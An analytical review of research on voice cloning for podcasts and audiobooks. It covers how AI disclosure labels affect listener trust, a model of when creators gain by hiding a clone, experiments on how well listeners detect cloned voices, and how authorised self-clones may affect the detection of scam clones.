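It isn't clear how much of this applies to cloned narration. A professor who grades with AI delegates a judgement, while an author whose clone reads her essay delegates only the reading. If people mainly object to the lack of human thought, she should be judged less harshly. But in the experiments, people who disclosed using AI only for proofreading were still judged more harshly, and podcast listeners may value the reading as much as the text.

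Other experiments found narrower effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, a 2025 experiment on a representative sample of UK adults, found that the label made content seem less accurate but had "limited broader effects". *From AI labels to trust* found that an AI label on AI-generated videos made them seem less authentic but didn't directly change viewers' trust or their willingness to share the videos.

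Participants in these two experiments answered questions about the content, whereas Schilke and Reimann asked about the person who disclosed. A podcaster has more to lose from doubts about the person than from doubts about the content. There is also less evidence on disclosure alone than the number of studies suggests. *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, a review of AI in journalism, found ten studies on disclosure, but only some separated its effect from that of AI authorship.

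### What the wording changes

People can infer a creator's intent from the wording of a label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, reviews earlier tests in which people understood "AI Generated" correctly but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone wanted to mislead them. An author who labeled her audiobook with the EU's legal term, "deep fake", could therefore give listeners the impression that she meant to deceive them.

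Even a neutral label can lead people to overestimate AI's role. According to LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, Altay and Gilardi linked readers' distrust of AI-labelled headlines to an assumption that AI had done all the work. Someone who sees only "AI-generated" on an essay read by a cloned voice might likewise conclude that a chatbot wrote it. A label such as "I wrote this essay, and an AI copy of my voice reads it" would prevent that and tell listeners that the author agreed to the clone.

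More detail doesn't necessarily bring more trust. LeeYouk describes an experiment with news disclosures that covered AI use, human oversight and accountability. Readers preferred the detailed versions and checked sources more often, but they reported less trust and subscribed less. Detailed disclosure could therefore help readers while hurting the publisher.

The reason for using AI matters too. In a study of generated news images by Li and Lu, which LeeYouk also reviews, people responded better when the news organisation said it wanted to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. Even when it gave the privacy reason, they trusted it less than an organisation that used photographs. A host who cloned her voice after an illness would probably be received better than one who wanted to avoid studio fees.

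Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish labels that describe how content was made from labels that warn it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings were better suited to discouraging people from sharing them. A descriptive label is accurate for an authorised clone and a warning is accurate for a scam, so platforms that put the same "AI" label on both give the scam the milder notice.

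LeeYouk built a system with much more detailed credits. Creators record which technique they used and why, attach source images and mark the altered regions, and viewers can look up a creator's earlier disclosures. Fifteen creators each uploaded three posts about the conflict between the US and Iran, and 15 viewers each assessed nine posts. Creators said the credits helped them explain their decisions. Viewers consulted the credits, but those who approved of a disclosure did not always trust what the picture showed. The sample is small, and people are more suspicious of war pictures than of a newsletter column read aloud.

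LeeYouk interviewed a creator of finance content who had used AI to extend magazine pictures and hadn't disclosed it. The creator considered the edits minor and feared that viewers would assume the whole post was AI and scroll past. Creators could reason the same way about cloned voice-overs, which YouTube treats as minor edits.

### Where people look, and when they listen

A visible label also competes for attention with whatever it describes. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces. Each face appeared with "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or no label, so some labels were false. People glanced at labelled faces more often but more briefly, and total viewing time didn't increase.

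False labels produced a larger P3, a brain response that psychologists associate with revising a judgement, but didn't change the signal that tracks emotional response. Brain responses didn't differ between real and generated faces, and Mitrevska's team concludes that viewers had little basis for rejecting a wrong label.

That conclusion may be too strong. The team had first asked 169 people to rate generated faces, to find ones that people consistently recognised as artificial. And a viewer's brain can hardly detect a conflict between a label and a face unless the viewer has some idea where the face came from.

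Little of this applies to audio, because listeners have to sit through a spoken notice, whereas viewers can glance at a label. None of these experiments compared a notice at the start with reminders throughout, which is the choice podcasters face under the EU's Code of Practice.

### Tests with voices

An experiment with audiobooks suggests that an AI label does a narrator little harm. Ahrens-Schwabe and Kosch (2025), in *AI Voices and The Audiobook*, played 500 audiobook listeners four one-minute excerpts each, read either by professional narrators or by voices from ElevenLabs' software. They told some listeners in each group that the voice was AI and told the others nothing. Ahrens-Schwabe, Kosch and colleagues (2026), in *Who cares about artificial intelligence?*, report that ratings of the two kinds of voice barely differed, and that listeners' expectations didn't change the comparison.

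However, these listeners had no relationship with the narrator that could make them feel let down. The excerpts were also literary, and listeners expect something different from a memoir in its author's cloned voice.

The sound of an AI voice may do a creator little harm. Radio Ink's *Study* (2026) describes a test in which listeners aged 18 to 45 heard a human or an AI radio voice without being told which. On the first clip, 60% found the human voice appealing and 61% the AI voice. The only significant difference was that 33% called the human funny, against 26% for the AI. If listeners rate a labelled voice of this quality lower, they are probably reacting to the label.

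In audio, the clearest sign that disclosure puts listeners off comes from music. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (ProMarket, 2026) found that people liked AI-generated songs better than human-made ones, but once told that the songs were AI, they were less keen to hear them again and would pay less. The effect came mainly from pop listeners, so genre seems to matter.

Podcast listeners predict a stronger reaction. In a survey by Sounds Profitable, 47% said they would be less likely to continue with a favourite podcast if it introduced AI voices, according to Radio Ink's *Edison’s Evolving Ear Finds Limits to AI Acceptance in Audio*. In separate research by Edison, several people said they would feel "cheated" or "robbed" if a host they had thought was human turned out to be AI. People often predict their own behaviour badly, but these answers at least concern a host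 they already like, unlike the audiobook experiment.

In *Voices of Authority?!*, Hebbel-Seeger (2026) played 60 people a five-and-a-half-minute podcast episode with two synthetic hosts and told one group that AI had made it. He writes that this group felt less need to check the facts. But the scale published with his results runs from 1 for "fully agree" to 5 for "disagree", and on that scale his averages mean that the informed group felt more need to check. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the experiment does not support either conclusion.

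Some labels mark a recording as trustworthy instead of as AI-generated, and Spotify's green tick works somewhat like one. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the synthetic parts of 20 clips. About half the clips, chosen at random, carried the words "This originates from a verified source". The label didn't reliably change how well people found the synthetic parts or how they rated the voice, but people spent about half a minute less on clips that had it. The participants had been told to look for fakes, so casual listeners might rely on such a label more.

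Two experiments used clones of real people. In *Digital Lyrebirds*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray gave each participant $1.25 to keep or hand to a partner. The partner could then keep all the proceeds or roll a die that gave the participant a five-in-six chance of $3.50. Before deciding, participants heard the partner ask for the money in either a random voice or a clone of the participant's own voice.

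More people handed over the money when they heard their own voice, and telling them the partner was an AI agent didn't weaken this effect. As the legal scholar Eyal Zamir points out in a review for Jotwell, the disclosure was only about the partner, so participants weren't told that the voice was a copy of theirs. A familiar-sounding voice may still persuade people who know they are dealing with a machine. It is unclear whether this holds for a favourite podcaster's voice, since people may respond to their own voice for different reasons.

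*Known-Voice Cloning* comes closer to the situation of a host and an audience. It recruited 65 followers of two content creators online and checked that they knew the creator's name and recent work. Kuch and her co-authors had a virtual character read trivia for about 43 seconds, once in a clone of the creator's voice and once in a cloned voice the followers didn't know. The followers' trust in the character was no closer to their trust in the creator with the familiar voice than with the unfamiliar one. In written comments, five followers called the unfamiliar voice natural or pleasant, and one said so of the familiar voice. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the researchers' suggestion that people who know a voice well notice small departures from it. Regular listeners may therefore be the hardest to satisfy with a clone of a host's voice.

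The researchers didn't vary what they disclosed, however. To test the effect of disclosure, researchers would need to play a host's regular listeners either a real reading or a clone, and tell only some of them which it was. Without such an experiment, we can only guess from the findings on text that disclosure hurts the host, and from the audiobook findings that the harm is small.

### When hiding a clone pays

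Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a mathematical model of a platform that requires creators to label AI content and catches some of those who don't. A piece made with AI is worth *v* to viewers, compared with 1 for a piece made without it. The model has four other quantities that matter here:

- *f* is the fraction of the worth that remains once viewers see an AI label.
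- *k* is a further fraction, which applies if the platform catches a creator who hid the AI.
- *β* is the chance that the platform detects AI.
- *p* is the penalty for hiding it.

Leaving out the platform's commission and the cost of production, which are the same either way, a creator who uses AI can expect:

- with a label: *fv*
- without a label: *β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*

Suppose the clone's reading is worth 1, as much as a real one, with *f* = 0.6, *k* = 0.5 and no penalty. A labelled episode always earns 0.6. An unlabelled one earns 1 if the platform misses it and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if the platform catches it, so it earns 1 − 0.7*β* on average, where *β* is the chance of being caught. That is more than 0.6 when *β* is below 0.4/0.7, or about 57%. If *β* is 30%, an unlabelled episode earns 0.79 on average. If *β* is 80%, it earns 0.44, and labelling is the better choice.

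In general, for *v* = 1, hiding pays when *β* < (1 − *f*) / (1 − *fk* + *p*). Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Situation | *f* | *k* | *p* | Hiding pays if the chance of detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 57% |
| The platform adds a penalty | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 44% |
| The audience hardly minds AI | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 18% |
| Being caught costs no extra trust | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

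These values only illustrate the formula. Nobody has measured *f* or *k* for cloned narration, and a 20% fall in trust isn't the same as a 20% fall in what an audience will pay or watch. Still, if listeners mind cloned narration as little as the audiobook experiment suggests, even weak detection should be enough to leave creators better off disclosing.

A creator can also record the piece herself. If the platform keeps 30%, she earns 0.70 from a real reading in the example and 0.42 from a labelled clone, so the clone is worth using only if it saves her more than 0.28 in time and money. If she hides that it is a clone, even a small saving makes it attractive.

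In the full model, *f* varies from creator to creator. When all three choices occur, creators whose audiences accept AI use it and label it, those whose audiences mind it more use it and hide it, and those whose audiences mind it most don't use it. By the same logic, voluntary labels would appear mainly where listeners care least. Creators also tend to consider labels less important than audiences do. In the vignette experiment *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026), people who took the writer's perspective were less likely to consider disclosure necessary than those who took the reader's.

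A voluntary scheme has no penalty, so it relies on detection and the audience's reaction. Platforms labelled 61% of the marked images and videos that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded, barely above the threshold in the example. A cloned voice over ordinary footage is probably less likely to be labelled.

An exemption such as YouTube's for cloned voice-overs goes further, because the creator breaks no rule by staying silent. If the audience agreed that she had done nothing wrong, *k* would be 1, and silence would always be her better choice. But listeners can feel cheated even when YouTube doesn't require disclosure. The exemption protects her from the platform's penalty, but not from the reaction of a fan or colleague who recognises the clone.

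Wu's team models a single piece of content, so the model underestimates the risk to a regular podcaster. If each cloned episode had a 5% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one exposure in 50 episodes would be 92%. Exposure would also make listeners wonder about the other 49. The threat hardly affects a scammer who abandons each account after a week, because he has no reputation to lose.

In the model, mandatory disclosure always makes AI use more visible and lowers creators' total profit. It raises the platform's profit only when the quality of AI content and the savings from it are both moderate. Once AI content is good enough, better detection reduces the platform's profit, and the platform earns most by setting the penalty at zero. A platform in that position would have a commercial reason to exempt good voice clones from disclosure, though this doesn't show that YouTube had that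 motive.

### If only some clones carry a label

Wu's model assumes that viewers give unlabelled content its full value no matter how many other items are labelled, but experiments on mixed feeds suggest that labels on some items can change how people judge the rest.

When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Mitrevska and colleagues report that this persists even after researchers explain how the labelling works. According to LeeYouk, Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar effect with pictures. Labelling AI images reduced belief in the claims they illustrated, whether true or false, and increased belief in false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images.

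Not every experiment finds the effect. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sietsema and colleagues in which unlabelled misinformation gained no credibility. The effect probably depends on what people think a missing label means, and someone who has never noticed an AI label on a podcast won't infer anything from its absence.

An older experiment suggests that labels can reduce trust in the items that have them. Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans, and described some as written by AI. People trusted the supposed AI profiles less only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect.

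Applied to voices, the two findings predict different things when some self-clones have labels and others don't:

| Recording | Implied truth effect | Suspicion in mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| Self-clone with a label | Little change | Loses trust |
| Self-clone without a label | People more readily take it for a real reading | Loses trust if people suspect it |
| Real recording without a label | People more readily believe it, correctly | May lose trust if it sounds flat or odd |
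| Scammer's clone without a label | People more readily take it for the real person | Loses trust if people suspect it |

Both effects could occur in the same feed, and both would make hiding more attractive. If partial labelling raised the value of an unlabelled episode in the worked example from 1 to 1.1 and lowered *f* from 0.6 to 0.5, hiding would be the better choice up to a detection rate of about 71%, instead of 57%. Each creator who stopped labelling would make the remaining labels rarer and so more conspicuous.

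Casey Newton plans to add question-and-answer sessions in his real voice to a podcast that his clone otherwise reads. Listeners who had stopped thinking about the clone would then have a real voice to compare it with. The Airbnb evidence on mixed sets suggests they might trust the cloned columns less, even with the same disclosure notice.

Newton could avoid at least the implied truth effect by labelling everything, with "recorded by me" on the real sessions and "read by my AI voice" on the columns. Mitrevska and her co-authors make a case for labelling human-made content as well as AI content. This would work within a single show, where one person controls every label, but it would help less with a stranger's clip on another site, because a scammer can say "recorded by me" in the cloned voice.

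## Can listeners tell a clone from the speaker?

In experiments, listeners can tell clones of strangers' voices from real recordings somewhat better than chance at best, and sometimes no better than chance. They may do better with a voice they know well, but the few studies of this are small and mostly used old cloning software.

### Clones of strangers

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used ElevenLabs' instant cloning to copy the voices of 220 Americans from two recorded answers each. They then ran two experiments with a total of 604 listeners.

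In one study, 304 people heard two clips with different words and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be AI. When both clips were real recordings of one speaker, the typical listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was the speaker's clone, the typical listener answered "same" 83% of the time. When the clips came from a real speaker and a similar-sounding stranger, the figure was only 11%.

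The other 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. On average they correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones.

In October 2024, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues cloned the voices of 40 speakers with ElevenLabs' Multilingual v2 model, using about four minutes of audio each. Their paper, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), reports that fifty British listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Listeners more easily spotted voices that ElevenLabs' software had invented without copying a particular person, judging only 41% of them to be human.

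Differences in how the recordings were prepared may explain part of the gap between the two results. Lavan's team removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both the real recordings and the clones. In Barrington's experiment, every listener correctly judged the same six clips, all of them real recordings with audible noise, mouth clicks and "ums". Podcast editors often cut those sounds, so an edited recording of a real host may be harder to recognise as real than an unedited one.

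For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote four scripts for the opening of a scam call, such as a fake warning from a bank, and had both human speakers and AI voices read them. Twenty-two people judged 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds and got 37.5% right, which is worse than guessing.

The scoring may account for much of that. Listeners could answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. Someone who answered "unsure" for a quarter of the clips and guessed at the rest would score 37.5% on average. The researchers also calculated how well listeners could tell the two kinds of voice apart, and found that they hardly could. That is the safer conclusion, though the sample was small. The AI voices were stock voices from the company Play.ht, so the experiment doesn't show how well people detect an impersonation.

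The listeners treated "um", pauses and emotion as signs of a human, but the scripts for both the human and AI voices included "ums". They also often mistook flat human readings for AI. A host who reads a script in a monotone could therefore be accused of using a clone, while an expressive clone might go unnoticed.

### What "60% correct" means

Two listeners can both recognise 60% of clones and still differ greatly in their ability to tell clones from real recordings. Suppose Ann and Ben each hear 100 clones and 100 real recordings, and each calls 60 of the clones fake. Ann also calls 10 of the real recordings fake, while Ben calls 60 fake. Ann can hear a difference, but Ben can't and just answers "fake" often.

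Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates sensitivity (how well someone tells the two apart) from response bias (how readily they answer "fake"). It assumes that each clip gives the listener an impression of fakeness. These impressions vary along a bell curve, with a higher average for clones than for real recordings, and the listener answers "fake" when an impression passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

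*d′* = *z*(share of clones called fake) − *z*(share of real recordings called fake)

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Ann's *d′* is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5, and Ben's is 0.

Barrington's listeners called 60.8% of the clones fake. They recognised 67.4% of the real voices as real and called the other 32.6% fake. The *z* values for the two "fake" rates are 0.274 and −0.451, and the difference between them is a *d′* of 0.725.

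The usual measure of response bias, *c*, is minus half the sum of the same two values. Here it is 0.09, and a positive value means listeners had some reluctance to answer "fake". The table shows the same calculation for other experiments. Its last column gives the theory's prediction for a listener who hears one clone and one real recording and has to pick the clone.

| Experiment | Clones or fakes called fake | Real recordings called fake | *d′* | *c* | Would pick the clone from a pair |
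|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.73 | 0.09 | 70% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones only | 42% | 38% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 53% |
| Newsreaders' voices, 2026 | 63% | 30% | 0.86 | 0.10 | 73% |
| Online listening game, 2021 | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 | 0.00 | 80% |
| Online listening game, 2026 | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 | −0.10 | 74% |

The values come from group averages, which can differ slightly from a listener-by-listener analysis. Lavan's team analysed each listener separately and also got a *d′* of 0.10.

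The last two rows come from Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026). They collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online game, with fakes from 138 speech systems, and compared the results with those from a 2021 version that had 472 players. Players caught nearly the same share of fakes in both versions but recognised fewer of the real recordings in the later one. They conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech, not worse at hearing fakes.

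If players had kept their 2021 sensitivity and only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes, about 80% of them. They caught 71%, so they had also become worse at telling real voices from fakes, probably because the fakes had improved.

Even the growth in suspicion may be partly an effect of the test. Lavan's listeners judged 81% of the human voices to be human when the other voices were invented by AI, but only 62% of the same recordings when the others were clones. Hearing convincing fakes made them doubt real voices within a single session. Players of the 2026 game heard better fakes than players in 2021, so they might have doubted real recordings more even if nothing had changed in their daily lives. The players had also chosen to play a game about spotting fakes.

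In experiments, usually about half the clips are fake, a much larger share than a podcast listener hears. If 10 of every 1,000 clips were clones, a person who judged them as well as Barrington's listeners did would correctly call 6 of the clones fake, but would also call 323 of the 990 real recordings fake. Fewer than 2% of the clips they called fake would be clones, so honest hosts would often be falsely accused.

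### Voices the audience knows

Barrington's and Lavan's listeners had never met the speakers, whereas a podcaster's audience may have heard hundreds of hours of the host. That familiarity probably helps listeners spot a clone. *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain* (Kanber, Lally and colleagues, 2025) found that the brain represents the voices of people we know personally in finer detail. A listener with a precise memory of a voice can compare a clone with the real speaker, while a stranger can only judge whether it sounds human. Lavan and colleagues likewise expect that a clone that fools strangers may not convince people who know the speaker well.

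One experiment seems to contradict this. According to Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, people who knew a university professor recognised his cloned voice in only 37% of cases. But the original study, Barnekow, Binder and colleagues (2021), in *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes*, gives 37% as the average for all 102 listeners, many of whom had never heard him. They had cloned his voice from about three hours of lectures and mixed 11 fake clips with 10 real ones. The groups differed widely:

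| Listeners | Number | Clones recognised | All clips judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew him only from online lectures | 19 | 55% | 57% |
| Students who knew him in person | 14 | 63% | 67% |
| Faculty members and colleagues | 17 | 27% | 38% |
| Others, about two-thirds of whom didn't know his voice | 52 | 27% | 33% |
| Everyone | 102 | 37% | 43% |

His students together recognised about 58% of the clones. Familiarity with his voice may not explain this, because his colleagues, who presumably knew him too, did no better than the group made up mostly of strangers. Barnekow's team suggests that the students did well because they were younger and probably had better hearing, worked with computers, and may have tried harder or replayed the clips despite being asked to listen once.

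People who couldn't hear any difference should have got about half the clips right, but the other groups scored lower. The researchers had added effects such as noise and reverb to the real recordings so that their professional quality wouldn't give them away. Some listeners judged by noise, reverb or a "tinny" sound, so they may have mistaken these effects for signs of a fake, which would push their scores below chance.

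Gohsen's own experiment used clones of four newsreaders from NBC and the BBC, including Lester Holt and Sophie Raworth. Thirty volunteers heard about 15 seconds of each real voice, then judged clips of 11 to 15 seconds and got 67% right. The newsreaders are famous, but the experiment took place in Germany, and the researchers didn't analyse whether the volunteers already knew the voices. The result mainly shows how well people can judge clips of a voice they have just heard for the first time.

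In *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*, a 2024 brain-imaging study, participants learned four speakers' voices, along with their faces and names, until they could identify them almost perfectly. When they then judged whether real and fake voices matched a speaker they had learned, they still accepted some of the fakes.

Barrington and colleagues mention a large study of fabricated political speeches in which people did better, telling real from fake at least 80% of the time when they had both video and sound, though they did worse with sound alone. Most listeners know politicians' voices and recognise their cadences, so this fits the idea that familiarity helps, although the video clearly helped too.

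*Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* reports an experiment with followers of two online creators, which is still the closest match to a creator's audience. In 17 written comments about the creators' clones, participants said they recognised the voice, and they often added that it differed from the original. But a stiff animated character spoke the lines, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to tell a clone from a real recording.

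In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* (2025), Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan cloned the voices of pairs of friends and compared how 47 of these people and 47 strangers rated the clones and the real recordings. Lavan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on that study, report that strangers rated the clones as warmer and more competent than the recordings. The more similar friends found a clone to the person, the more they liked it.

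This suggests that a clone can please new listeners while regular ones notice what is missing. In the creators' own tests, Casey Newton's friends agreed that his second clone sounded exactly like him, but Noah Kagan's editor worked out that Kagan's was AI. None of these studies tested a podcast's regular listeners on a mix of real and cloned episodes, so whether a loyal audience would catch a good clone remains unknown.

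### From the laboratory to a podcast feed

Almost everyone in these experiments knew that some voices were fake, and their only task was to spot them. Barrington and colleagues warn that people paying less attention are more likely to be fooled. Their identity experiment comes closest to ordinary listening because they gave no warning about AI. Most people in it accepted the clone.

Context also affects what people suspect. One of Bhatti's participants called a clip AI because they assumed a bank would automate its customer calls. Some of Gohsen's participants called clips fake because the news sounded implausible, although the clones read the same texts as the real newsreaders. Unlike a fake that offers stock tips, a cloned host who says ordinary things in the usual feed gives listeners no such reason for doubt.

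Audiences usually hear a voice for longer than they would in Barrington's study, where clips averaged about five seconds, and people did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips in which someone read a question aloud and then answered it. The unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers couldn't fully separate the two effects. Kagan's editor also needed time, and realised only by the end that the voice was AI.

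A clone reading a column or a memoir has the advantage of a script, but it has to stay convincing for minutes or hours, while a scam call needs to convince for only a few seconds. Barrington's team suggests that people who doubt a caller should ask open-ended questions and keep the caller talking. Podcast listeners can't do that, although a host can help by regularly appearing in live conversation.

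Sun and colleagues report that audio quality affects how well people recognise synthetic speech. A phone line or messaging app can hide a clone's flaws, but it can also make a real voice sound artificial. Many of Barrington's listeners relied on background noise, which did not generally distinguish real recordings from clones.

Distraction may matter less than expected. Gohsen's volunteers got 68% of clips right when they only listened and 66% when they also had to press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1 on a screen. The difference wasn't significant. They did best, at 75%, when the clips accompanied news footage that didn't show the speaker. This part came last, so practice may have helped, though the researchers found no clear sign of practice effects earlier. Someone washing up may therefore hear flaws almost as well as someone sitting still, if they have some reason to wonder whether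 the voice is cloned.

A few cloned words in a real recording are probably the hardest fakes to notice. Among the earlier studies that Gohsen and colleagues review, the lowest accuracy was 16%, for clips that mixed real and fake speech. Participants in that study could choose between real, fake and partly fake, so guessing would have given about a third. Few listeners are likely to notice when a podcaster repairs one sentence with a clone, or when a fraudster changes one sentence of a real interview.

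The age of the software matters too, because a listener's success against an old clone shows little about a new one:

| Experiment | System | Age | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnekow and colleagues | Tacotron 2 with the WaveGlow vocoder | Both 2018 | Students would probably recognise fewer clones today |
| Gohsen and colleagues | TorToise, trained on at least an hour per voice | 2023 or earlier | Probably flatters listeners, though the team cleaned up the clones by hand |
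| *Known-Voice Cloning* | OpenVoice and XTTSv2 | About 2023 | Followers heard flaws that a newer clone may not have |
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs instant clones | Early 2025 at the latest | Probably flatters listeners a little |
| Lavan and colleagues | ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | In use in October 2024 | Little, since strangers were already close to guessing |
| Bhatti and colleagues | Play.ht stock voices | Early 2026 at the latest | Little, for the same reason |
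| Müller and Choong | 138 systems | Mixed, from 2018 onwards | The average hides weaker results on the newer types |

In one experiment by Müller and Choong, players caught 75.4% of fakes from the older family of systems that includes Tacotron 2, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services such as ElevenLabs. A software detector got 94.5% of all the clips right, far more than the players, though it too can fail on unfamiliar systems.

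In 2021, Barnekow's team found that a model trained on one hour of Angela Merkel's speeches was unusable, and they needed three hours of speech to clone the professor's voice. Qwen3-TTS and Voxtral, both released in 2026, clone a voice from three seconds of audio. The experiments on the professor, the newsreaders and the online creators all used systems from about 2023 or earlier, so newer systems may not have the flaws that helped people tell a familiar voice from its clone.

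## Do authorised clones make unauthorised ones harder to spot?

Listeners often fail to recognise voice clones, so many people have only a limited skill to lose. Even so, creators who publish clones of themselves could make audiences easier to fool in three ways:

- Listeners who notice that a voice sounds synthetic may stop treating that as a sign of fraud.
- Listeners may learn a host's voice partly from his clone, so that a scammer's clone of him sounds right to them.
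- Listeners who hear clones every day may stop checking who is behind a recording.

Openly labelled self-clones could also make unauthorised clones easier to spot, by teaching people what the software can do and making them more wary.

No published experiment seems to have let people get used to authorised clones and then tested how they respond to unauthorised ones. Existing studies each test at most one step of the argument. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* comes closest, but its researchers measured personality impressions, not detection. A direct test would follow a host's regular listeners for some weeks. One group would hear a labelled clone of him, another an unlabelled clone and a third only real recordings, and all three would then receive a fake investment offer in his voice.

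### When sounding synthetic stops being a warning

Suppose that in one year a podcaster's followers come across 800 real recordings of him and 20 fraudulent clones. A listener who can hear that a clip is synthetic knows it is a fraud, because the podcaster has never published a synthetic clip. He then starts narrating with his own clone and publishes 180 authorised clips. The listener can still hear that a clip is synthetic but can no longer conclude that it is a fraud, because only 20 of the 200 synthetic clips that followers now come across, or 10%, are fraudulent.

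Real listeners make mistakes, so the table repeats the calculation for software that correctly judges 94.5% of real clips and the same share of clones, matching the overall accuracy of the detector in Müller and Choong's game. It also repeats it for a person who, like Barrington and colleagues' listeners, calls 61% of clones and 33% of real voices fake.

| Who is listening | Share of suspected clips that are fraud, before the authorised clone | After 180 authorised clips |
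|---|---|---|
| Someone who never makes a mistake | 100% | 10% |
| Software that is right 94.5% of the time | 30% | 8% |
| An average listener in Barrington's experiment | 4.5% | 3.2% |

Authorised clones make unauthorised ones only slightly harder to spot for the average listener, because real recordings wrongly suspected of being fake already far outnumbered the frauds. The effect is greatest for people who can hear the difference between a real voice and a clone, such as a podcaster's most devoted followers, and for anyone who relies on detection software.

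The damage also depends on where the authorised clips go. If all 180 stay in the podcaster's own feed, a synthetic clip anywhere else is still certain to be a fraud. If fans repost 30 of them elsewhere, 50 synthetic clips are outside the feed and 40% of them are fraudulent.

Labels work in a similar way. In September 2026, platforms labelled 61% of marked images and videos. If the same share of authorised clips carried a visible label, about 70 would have none, and frauds would make up 22% of the unlabelled synthetic clips. If every authorised clip had a label, an unlabelled synthetic clip would again be a sure sign of fraud, as long as scammers didn't copy the label. But labelling only some clips can make people more likely to believe the unlabelled ones.

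People may also want detection software to identify whose voice a clone copies, but it can name the wrong person. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026) tested this on professional voice actors. The software wrongly matched 12% to 19% of clones to another actor on its list. When the cloned person wasn't on the list, it wrongly matched about half of the clones to someone who was. Consent makes no difference to these errors, so an actor's licensed clone can lead to a false claim that someone has copied a colleague.

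An older experiment shows how an innocent explanation can reduce suspicion. For *Hello, It's Me* (2021), researchers held interviews in which one interviewer spoke in a fake voice. The voice was fairly poor, so they told most participants that this interviewer was ill. No participant showed suspicion during the conversation. The researchers left out the excuse in four interviews, and those participants were more sceptical when questioned afterwards.

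Four interviews are too few to measure the effect, but an authorised clone would permanently provide this kind of excuse. A follower who notices odd stresses in an investment tip could conclude that the podcaster had used his AI voice again. News programmes could have the same problem. Gohsen and colleagues describe an attack in which a newsreader's cloned voice speaks over stock footage, and report that in 2023 someone cloned newsreaders from the German programme *Tagesschau* to spread false claims about the war in Ukraine and Covid-19. If the programme used cloned voices for its own narration, a flat reading would no longer be a useful clue.

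### Learning a voice from its clone

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reviews research in which listeners tended to mistake two recordings of one speaker for two people, but did so less often if they knew the speaker. Familiar listeners have presumably learned how much the person's voice varies. If much of what they have heard came from a clone, they may also come to accept the clone's quirks as normal for that person. A scammer's clone made with similar software would then sound less strange to them, though nobody has tested this last step.

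Tang and Groh found that most people already hear little difference between a person's voice and its clone. They collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of short clips and decided whether one person had spoken both. The voices belonged to 100 public figures, and the clones came from Cartesia, a commercial speech company.

| What the listener compared with a real recording | Judged to be the same person |
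|---|---|
| Another part of the same recording | 91% |
| A different real recording of the same person | 69% |
| A clone of the same person | 59% |
| A real recording of someone else of similar age, gender and accent | 26% |

Listeners judged the clone to be a different person 41% of the time, but they made the same judgement about 31% of genuine second recordings. In about four-fifths of trials, they also failed to pick the speaker's name from a list of four. Regular followers probably hear a bigger difference between a host and his clone, so their ability to spot fakes could decline more if they get used to the clone.

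Knowing a voice may not help people spot a clone of it, and could even make it harder. Hope McVean, a PhD student at Lancaster University, reports preliminary results from 120 people in an article for CREST, a British centre for security research. Accuracy on AI clips was 63% for Donald Trump's voice and about 73% for that of Linus Sebastian, who has a smaller following. One listener concluded that the speaker must really be Trump because he seemed to be an "idiot".

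Two voices are too few to separate the effect of fame from differences in the clones. Barnekow and colleagues found that students who knew a professor's voice recognised his clones about twice as often as other listeners. If McVean is right, though, listeners judge a famous person's clone partly by whether it behaves as they expect. A scammer would then gain more from imitating a host's opinions and catchphrases than from the audience's familiarity with the host's authorised clone.

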